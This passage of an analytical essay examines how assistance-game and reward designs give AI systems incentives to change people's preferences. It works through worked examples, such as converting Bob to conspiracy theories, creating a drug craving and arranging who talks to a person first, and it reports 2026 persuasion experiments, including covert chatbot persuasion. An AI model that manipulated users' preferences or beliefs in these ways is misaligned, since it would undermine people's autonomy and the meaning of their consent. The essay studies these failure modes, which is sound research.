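| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |

If current preferences count, the AI converts Bob despite his objection at the first step, because he will approve at the next two. Over only two steps, it would earn 0 by converting him and 20 by doing nothing, so it would leave him alone. If final preferences count, the AI would convert him even over a single step, because he has changed by the time his opinion counts.

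Carroll and colleagues prove that this happens quite generally when current preferences count. Their theorem covers cases with two cognitive states, in which one action moves the person permanently from the first to the second. If the AI can earn a higher average reward per step in the second state, it has an incentive to move the person there once it plans far enough ahead. Suppose that the assistant decides about the drug every day, and that changing the person is so unpleasant that it reduces the reward by 100, once. Even if the assistant knew exactly what unchanged people want, it would earn an average of 2 a day from them. It earns 5 a day from changed people, so the extra 3 a day makes up for the loss of 100 in 34 days.

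Making an AI plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives and creates others. In another of their examples, showing clickbait gets a recommender system a higher reward today but loses the user's trust later. A system that considers only the next step chooses the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it.

### Which preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a history. The table shows what an AI using each one would do to Bob if he started out disliking conspiracy theories and the AI could plan at least three steps ahead.

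| Standard | Preferences that count | Effect on Bob | Influence it encourages or rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | those at the start | leaves him alone | encourages keeping people as they were |
| Real-time reward | those at each step | converts him | encourages moving people to preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | those at the end | converts him | does the same, and ignores all earlier objections |
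| Natural shifts | those the person would have had if the AI had done nothing | leaves him alone | gives no credit for improving on the natural course |
| Constrained real-time | those at each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | leaves him alone | rules out all influence on preferences, often leaving only inaction |
| Myopic | those at the present step, with no planning ahead | leaves him alone | ignores the delayed benefits of influence, but also the delayed harm |
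| Privileged | one set that the designer considers correct | depends on the set | encourages any influence that serves that set |
| ParetoUD | every set the person could have, none of which may do worse than under inaction | leaves him alone | allows only influence that no set counts as a loss |

They match several of these standards, with simplifications, to existing systems. A recommender trained on clicks is closest to the real-time standard, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers resembles the final standard, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

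Counting initial preferences seems the safest choice, and it is the closest to an assistance game with a fixed θ. But it protects Bob only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him that way, and if he stops believing the theories, it will convert him back. Asking him again later may not help, because he will say he is happy as he is.

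This standard doesn't always keep people as they were, either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek most wants to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves his initial preferences encourages him until he becomes a poet and finds that he hates it. He then scores each further step at −10, but the AI continues to encourage him because his earlier self would have approved.

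The drug example shows similar problems in two situations besides the one where the assistant can create a craving. In the first, the person wants the drug but wishes they didn't, and has booked a treatment that will end the craving. After the treatment they would refuse the drug, but the assistant can cancel the booking. In the second, the person doesn't want the drug, but their friends will soon get them to crave it unless someone intervenes.

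| What the assistant does | By initial preferences | By final preferences | By the preferences they would have had without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a craving and gives the drug | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Asks the neutral question and leaves the person alone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cancels the treatment and gives the drug | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Lets the treatment go ahead and withholds the drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |
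| Lets the friends create a craving and gives the drug | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| Helps the person resist and withholds the drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that counts initial preferences doesn't create a craving, but it cancels a treatment that the person would welcome. One that counts final preferences makes the wrong choice in all three situations, since a person who craves the drug is the easiest to satisfy. One that counts the preferences the person would have had without it makes the right choice about the treatment, but it also counts a craving that it could have helped the person avoid.

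These figures leave out the person's wish to be rid of the craving. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express a person's preferences about their own preferences. If the designer gave keeping the appointment a value above 5, the assistant that counts initial preferences would no longer cancel it. But the designer would have to anticipate that wish, much as the designer in Carey and Everitt's chatbot example must anticipate a wish for obedience.

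Carroll and colleagues' own standard, ParetoUD, avoids harm as judged by any set of preferences, but it is extremely cautious. Suppose the assistant could remove a person's desire for the drug. A person without that desire would score receiving the drug at −5, so the standard forbids giving it even to someone who wants it and whose desire the assistant hasn't changed.

### Why the mathematics can't choose

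Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob, yet a rule that uses only the states, actions and rewards has to treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish them, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant in practice.

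The real-time standard assumes that Bob measures reward in the same units before and after his conversion. A defender of the standard might reply that the figures are wrong, and that if Bob dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first step far below −100. But to outweigh the converted Bob's scores, that penalty would have to grow with the number of steps, and the converted Bob could keep raising his scores in response. Armstrong's constants a and b pose the same problem, since we can't tell from behaviour alone how to compare a reward before a change with one after it.

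Insisting on a single fixed reward doesn't help either. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary decision process with one unchanging reward function can reproduce any way of scoring whole histories. The proof records the full history in the state, sets the reward to zero until the last step, and then makes the final reward equal to the history's score. A designer can therefore express even the standard that converts Bob as a fixed reward.

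This generalises the problem with Armstrong's compound reward. Even a fixed reward can give the assistant a motive to change what the person wants, depending on how the reward scores such changes. The assistant that creates a craving under θ″ has a correct model of the person. Fixing θ as the person's original wants stops the assistant from creating the craving, but also makes it cancel the treatment.

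### Preferences that drift and preferences that respond

An assistance game can allow preferences to change without letting the assistant change them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a repeated game in which the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance and the human signals each one through an action. Over many rounds, their algorithms guarantee the players at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same preferences, apart from a shortfall that becomes negligible per round. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

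The guarantee depends on the fixed sequence. To show why, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a game in which the assistant must name the human's current preference, but the human has only N − 1 signals for N possible preferences. In hindsight, some pair of policies would have been right in at least (N − 1)/N of the rounds by ignoring the rarest preference. While learning, however, the players randomise independently. Each signal can lead the assistant to name at most one preference more than half the time, so at least one preference is recognised no more than half the time.

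If each new preference is always the one the players are worst at recognising, they average at most 0.5 per round. With ten preferences, the best pair in hindsight averages at least 0.9, and the gap doesn't shrink with practice. The players don't reach even 63% of the best pair's average, since 63% of 0.9 is about 0.57.

Real people don't choose their preferences to confuse an assistant, so this worst case is a poor guide to how badly one would do in practice. Each round's reward depends on the human's current preference, so an assistant that could influence preferences could gain by making the human always want the same easily supplied thing. Its regret would then be close to zero, but this would be misleading, because regret compares the assistant only with other policies facing the same sequence of preferences and doesn't count its effect on that sequence.

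In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose making an AI's influence on people's preferences the main object of design. They treat alignment as a control problem in which the designer regulates how the AI affects the development of these preferences. They want this development to remain coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in good information, protected from manipulation, and empowering when the future is uncertain.

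Kanwal and Tran also distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, which can conflict within one person. This distinction works better than a single θ for describing the person who has booked the treatment, since their craving is an immediate want and their decision to stop is a long-term commitment. Kanwal and Tran don't treat all deliberate influence as an intrusion, and they point out that education and public health already try to shape preferences, for example about smoking.

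The proposal's conditions have to work together. Bob may sincerely endorse his new views after the AI has converted him, so endorsement alone would permit the conversion. Requiring good information might rule it out, but somebody must then decide what counts as good information. The proposal makes these judgements explicit but leaves them to designers.

### How far conversation with an AI moves people

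Armstrong's a′ can be brain surgery, but most AI systems can only talk to people. Several experiments from 2026 measure how much talking can sway them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the studies of political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation (median length 14 minutes). Elite debaters moved their ratings by 8.3 points relative to a conversation about another topic, and the AI moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

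The effect mostly faded. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate study, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

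People in these studies knew that someone was trying to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to an assistant that influences its user while helping with other things. The study assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. In one group, a chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation in another group moved it by 21. The small effect may partly reflect how seldom the subject came up.

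Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong persuasive effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. This is somewhat reassuring about present chatbots, although influence spread over many private conversations would be hard to detect.

A person's opinion can change without their preferences changing. Someone may come to support a policy because they now believe it will reduce poverty, while caring about poverty as much as before. Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence that much of the AI's advantage came from the number of factual claims it made. It averaged about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. These results suggest that the AI persuaded people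 largely by changing their beliefs, though the study didn't separate beliefs from values.

The distinction matters for the choice of standard because a cognitive state θ in a DR-MDP can include beliefs, so a careless designer could count a deceived person's new opinion as a new preference. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief should generally not count as a change of reward. If the assistant falsely tells someone that the drug will cure their insomnia, they may ask for it, but they still want a good night's sleep. An assistant that serves that want gains nothing from the lie, because the drug won't help them sleep.

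A change in behaviour doesn't prove that a person's preferences have changed either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour, but new beliefs can change people's actions as well as their opinions. In the charity study, the researchers told the AI to give facts about what a donation achieves, so a larger gift may show a new belief about the charity rather than greater generosity. To detect a changed preference, researchers would have to correct any false beliefs and then see whether people still chose differently, preferably months later. These experiments didn't do that, so they are much better evidence that an AI can change what people say and do than that it can change what they want.

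## Whether people have a settled reward to be learned

The person in the last section knew what they wanted both before and after the assistant changed them, but people often haven't settled what they want. Someone may know that they don't want the drug tonight but have never considered whether they want to live as a person who sometimes takes it. The standard assistance game draws θ before the assistant acts and shows it to the human, so it assumes that both questions already have answers.

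### Values that reflection has yet to produce

Jessica Taylor set out the doubt in a comment on Armstrong's forum post *uninfluenceable agents*, where she contrasted an optimist with a pessimist. The optimist (she gave Russell and Hadfield-Menell as examples) sees no reason to consider a learning process that doesn't treat true human values as a fact about the starting state, since the alternatives obviously invite bias. The pessimist replies that people's terminal values, the things they want for their own sake, don't exist at the start because people construct them by reflecting over time. On this view, a model in which these values come first and cause behaviour is false, and an assistant that uses it will learn the wrong values. The pessimist thinks that learning values means interpreting a person, and that somebody still has to stop the assistant from choosing a convenient interpretation.

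Another commenter replied that the values do exist at the start, because they are implicit in the algorithm that the brain runs, which comes before behaviour. An observer could interpret the same algorithm as pursuing different goals, but the commenter argued that some interpretations are more natural than others, and that a preference for simplicity should pick out the ones people would accept as correct. The commenter also asked why anyone should care today about values that will appear only after long reflection, and argued that people who do care already have those values in effect.

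Taylor answered that she had confused terminal values with ambitious ones, by which she meant coherent preferences about how the universe should be in the long run. The brain's algorithm produces behaviour now, and it would produce ambitious values after enough reflection:

- inverse reinforcement learning assumes: values → behaviour
- Taylor's account: algorithm → behaviour, and algorithm → ambitious values

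Values that a person reaches at the end of reflection can't cause what they do today, so today's behaviour isn't evidence of those values in the way the assistance game requires. Taylor thought people care about the outcome because they now want a certain kind of reflection to take place, which doesn't require them to hold the resulting values already.

The two commenters were partly arguing about definitions, as the second one admitted, but Taylor's point matters for θ. An algorithm's output depends on its input. A person's brain may already determine what they would conclude if they talked to their doctor first, or to a friend first, without determining which conversation takes place. A designer could define θ as the full list of these conditional conclusions, which would make it a settled fact. But this is Armstrong's compound reward again, and the assistant could still choose which conclusion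 the person reaches by arranging the conversation.

### Narrow and ambitious values

In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Paul Christiano draws the distinction that Taylor relied on. An ambitious learner learns a person's very long-term preferences well enough to keep pursuing them if that person died tomorrow. A narrow learner learns, for example, that the person is trying to make an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Christiano doubts that there is a unified "what I want" behind many of the questions an ambitious learner must answer, such as how to balance one's own welfare against other people's.

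Taylor thought many or most narrow values plausibly exist at the start. Whether the person wants the drug tonight is probably one of them. If so, the argument against steering still applies, provided its other premises hold and the assistant can't create a craving.

The proof of the guarantee still holds for ambitious values, because it requires only that θ be fixed in the assistant's own model. But if the person has no settled long-term preference, the posterior does not describe any real preference, and the assistant can become confident of an answer that the person would reject after thinking about it. In that case, the guarantee no longer protects what the person would come to value.

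In Taylor's view, neither kind of learning is enough by itself. The only plausible way she saw to learn ambitious values was through a process of reflection that people trust. But if people have such a process, they might as well use it to decide directly what the AI should do, which seems about as easy as using it to judge how valuable each outcome is. Narrow values have a different weakness, because they look incoherent to an agent that understands more than the person does. Suppose the person wants to keep an appointment because they believe it will end their craving, and the assistant knows that it won't. The wish to keep the appointment is real and settled, but the assistant can't determine from it whether to remind them of the time or cancel.

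Christiano is more hopeful about the narrow approach. People's clear present goals include staying in control of their AI systems and better understanding what they want. An assistant could use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals without guessing at anyone's ultimate values, and could keep asking as circumstances change. He grants that it isn't clear whether this is enough, because a very capable machine will eventually make plans that go far beyond correcting mistakes people would recognise.

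In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong says that people have no preferences about situations they have never considered, and he thinks a large loss is more likely in those situations than a large gain. He would therefore reject a future in which people's moral categories start to break down, though he would accept a hugely transformed one in which they still hold.

### Whether an assistant has to do moral philosophy

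In a 2016 post on CIRL, Stuart Armstrong concluded that even an AI properly motivated to learn human values would have to settle questions that people haven't settled, such as how to treat future populations, or what to do when someone's stated preferences conflict with their choices. It would have to do moral philosophy well and exactly as a human would, although nobody can define what "exactly as a human would" means.

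Wei Dai, a regular contributor to these debates, asked in the comments whether the researchers who proposed CIRL understood this. A commenter who had worked on inverse reinforcement learning answered that such methods aim to learn only short-term, instrumental preferences, and that people would then use AI assistants for everything, including thinking about far-reaching decisions. Dai replied that AI seems to help earliest with the activities people understand best mathematically, such as chess and finding proofs. Moral philosophy would be among the last, because people hardly know what they are doing when they try to work out their values, or how to recognise a correct answer. The result might be a powerful system built around people who don't know their own values, or wrongly think they do.

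Christiano suggested treating this as a separate problem of technology outpacing philosophy. He rejected the older view that people must answer many philosophical questions before building AI because the answers would be locked in at that point. He tentatively expected the harm from philosophical mistakes to be modest over the next "subjective century", and thought Dai overestimated how unevenly AI would help. Dai said he didn't mean to discourage Christiano's work, but was concerned that some researchers believed people have well-defined values and depart from them in predictable ways, in which case a variant of CIRL might be most of the solution.

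Dai's objection is more or less serious depending on what θ contains. If θ is supposed to contain someone's view on population ethics, the designers have locked in the assumption that this view exists. Christiano reported that Russell seemed to think instead that people have preferences about how to deliberate on moral questions, and that an assistant should learn these preferences and then carry out the deliberation in a way people endorse. Christiano found this position very reasonable, but he based his account of Russell's view on one conversation and warned that he might have misunderstood.

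Russell's published remarks partly fit that report. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that social media algorithms already change their users' preferences. He therefore doesn't think of preferences as fixed for life, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites him as acknowledging that preference change is one of the difficulties of his own approach. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes him as saying that no one he knows in the field wants to install a single universal set of values. He wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer and treat their predictions as uncertain and incomplete.

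Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) comes closest to the view of Taylor's pessimist. It describes laboratories that teach robots the preferences of people who have never stated them and may not be sure what they want. But people can have a settled preference and still be unsure what it is, and none of these remarks deals with a person who doesn't have one yet.

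### Values without a common scale

Reflection might also fail to produce a single reward. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some basic human values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure for ranking them. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies this to assistance games. A utility function puts all outcomes in a single order by giving each one a number. If Berlin is right, no such function represents a person's values completely, and the "true utility function" that the assistant tries to estimate doesn't exist. The standard game allows the assistant to be uncertain about which utility function the person has, but not about whether the person has one.

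Decision theorists have a milder version of the same idea. A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. In 1947, von Neumann and Morgenstern questioned whether preferences are complete, and in 1962 Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without this assumption (*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, 2026). A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences. The person clearly prefers an option only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Otherwise, the two options may be incomparable. This differs from indifference because a small improvement to one option need not make the person prefer it.

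Some experimental evidence supports this. The same paper cites work by Tversky and Shafir, who found that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict more. It also cites a 2022 study in which people who were allowed to defer made more consistent choices than people who had to choose. A model with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than the standard model of rational choice.

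Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show what happens when an assistant insists on an answer. Their person is fully rational but has two utility functions, ν₁ and ν₂. If forced to choose between incomparable options, the person combines the two as wν₁ + (1 − w)ν₂, with a weight w that varies from one occasion to the next around an average of t. To the assistant, this looks like a person with one utility function who makes random mistakes. The probability of choosing x over y is approximately

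Φ( [tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂] / [τ |Δ₁ − Δ₂|] )

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the advantages of x over y under each utility function, τ is the standard deviation of the weight, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The apparent noise, τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|, is largest when the two functions pull in opposite directions. If they agree exactly, it disappears.

Suppose the person in the drug example values both relief and a clear head. Giving the drug is worth +5 for relief and −5 for a clear head, and withholding it is worth 0 for both. If the weight on relief averages 0.4925 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the person says yes 44% of the time, the same as for the neutral question in the original example.

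An assistant that assumes this person has a settled want will misread them. If it asks on 25 separate days and hears 11 yeses and 14 noes, the three extra noes divide the odds by 4³, and its belief that the person wants the drug falls from 0.4 to 0.01. The assistant is then almost certain that giving the drug would be worth −5. But at the person's average weight, giving it is worth −0.075, about the same as withholding it. An assistant that considered other explanations might notice the problem, since someone who didn't want the drug would be expected to say yes only about five times.

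Forced answers also weaken the person's control. In Benavoli and colleagues' game, the assistant can carry out its proposal, do nothing, or let the person decide. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the assistant is certain of the person's utility and believes the person is error-prone, letting the person decide is never the best option. Here the person's choices vary because they have two real values that prevail on different days, but the assistant treats this variation as error. It would value doing nothing at 0 and letting the person decide at 0.44 × (−0.075) = −0.033, so it would do nothing without consulting them.

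### An assistance game with more than one reward

Benavoli and colleagues change the game in two ways. People may answer that two options are incomparable, and each outcome gets a list of scores, one for each utility function. The assistant then compares its actions by dominance, where one action dominates another only if it does better by every score. They prove that letting a rational person decide is never dominated, whether or not the assistant is uncertain. If the person also makes real mistakes and the assistant is uncertain, the best action depends on the case.

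Learning such preferences appears feasible, at least on a small scale. In a simulated example, their method recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 choices among 60 options, up to changes of scale that don't affect the choices. They expect that an assistant estimating several functions would be more uncertain and so would let people decide more often.

The no-steering argument still holds in this game if nature draws the whole list of utility functions before the first action, because the proof doesn't require θ to be a single number or ranking. Spizzirri's objection therefore counts against the usual form of the reward, but not against the idea of learning a fixed fact.

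The amendment gives less guidance about what to do. For the person who values both relief and a clear head, giving the drug scores (5, −5) and withholding it scores (0, 0), so neither dominates. Neither letting the person decide nor giving them the drug without asking is dominated. Benavoli and colleagues say that the assistant then remains undecided and takes no action. This rule is sensible, but it is an addition to the dominance comparison, and it favours whatever happens when the assistant does nothing. Spizzirri argues that a system with several objectives must eventually act on some implicit weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person each time, which becomes impractical when there are many decisions. Asking is practical when there is only one patient and one drug.

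Even a set of utility functions may not capture people's preferences. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that incomplete and intransitive preferences appear together in data on choices under uncertainty. Someone with intransitive preferences may prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C. If every function in a set ranks A above B and B above C, every one also ranks A above C, so the amended game can't represent this person. Models that allow both kinds of preference are coherent in principle, but the paper notes that nobody has tested one against data in the form that standard theories of risk use.

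### Fixing θ early or letting reflection define it

Incomparable values require a richer θ. Values that don't exist yet are harder to handle, because the designers have to choose when θ begins to exist. If they fix it at the start, the assistant may learn a long-term preference that the person doesn't have, much as the assistant with 25 answers learned a strong dislike of the drug from someone who was torn. If they define θ as whatever the person eventually concludes, it becomes a future event that the assistant can affect.

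Suppose the person will take a month to decide whether they want the drug in their life, and the delay lowers the reward by 0.5. Left alone, they will come to want it with probability 0.4. The assistant could arrange for a friend who enjoys the drug to talk to them first, which raises the probability to 0.7. It could also persuade them to settle the question today by drawing lots, with a 0.4 probability of a yes, and they would stick to the result. Giving the drug is worth 5 if they have decided they want it, and the assistant withholds it otherwise.

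| What the assistant arranges | Probability that the person concludes they want the drug | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| A month of undisturbed thought | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| A month that begins with the friend | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Drawing lots today | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The assistant calls the friend. If a designer prevented this by requiring the expected conclusion to stay at 0.4, the assistant would draw lots instead, because that produces a conclusion sooner. *uninfluenceable agents* describes this second problem with an agent that can either wait for a human to confirm its reward or randomise the reward itself. The agent has a reason to randomise when real learning is slow.

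Christiano's suggested definition of value contains both possibilities, since it counts an outcome as valuable to the extent that "I would/did judge it valuable after extensive deliberation." The assistant can gain by influencing a deliberation that "did" happen, but it can't alter the counterfactual one that "would" refers to. But Armstrong observed in his exchange with Taylor that narrow values come out the same under many different imagined conditions, while ambitious ones depend heavily on the details. The designers would settle much of the answer themselves by specifying who speaks to the person during the imagined month.

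Armstrong's *Learning (meta-)preferences* looks for a fixed fact in people's preferences about their own preferences. Some people wish they were less prejudiced or procrastinated less, and Armstrong proposes to count something as a bias only if the person would at some level call it one. To prevent manipulation, the AI would learn from behaviour it can't influence, such as everything the person did last year. But people rarely state such wishes unprompted, so the AI might have to work out what they would have endorsed if asked, and its choice of questions could affect the answer.

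These wishes can conflict too. Most people would like their choice between two desserts not to depend on a third that they reject. But a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy breaks that rule for a good reason. Armstrong would let a still higher preference decide such cases. Spizzirri replies that higher preferences are themselves values, which can be just as incomparable, so appealing to them either goes on forever or stops at an arbitrary point. He objects similarly to fixing a procedure of reflection instead of its result, because philosophers who favour such procedures disagree radically about what the procedures would produce.

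Spizzirri proposes keeping the specification open, so that a system's values keep forming through its interaction with people. He does not settle whether anyone can achieve this. He describes an assistant that builds emotional rapport until its users consent to things they would once have refused. A system whose values come from interaction with people would have an opportunity to shape those values in the same way.

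The view that Christiano attributed to Russell partly solves this problem. A person who doesn't know whether they want the drug in their life may already want a month of undisturbed thought before deciding. That wish is narrow and exists now, so it can be part of a fixed θ, and an assistant that respects it will neither call the friend nor suggest drawing lots. This works only where the person already has wishes about how to deliberate. If they would like to hear from other people but have never considered who should speak first, the assistant or its designers will have to decide, and the order may determine what the person comes to want.
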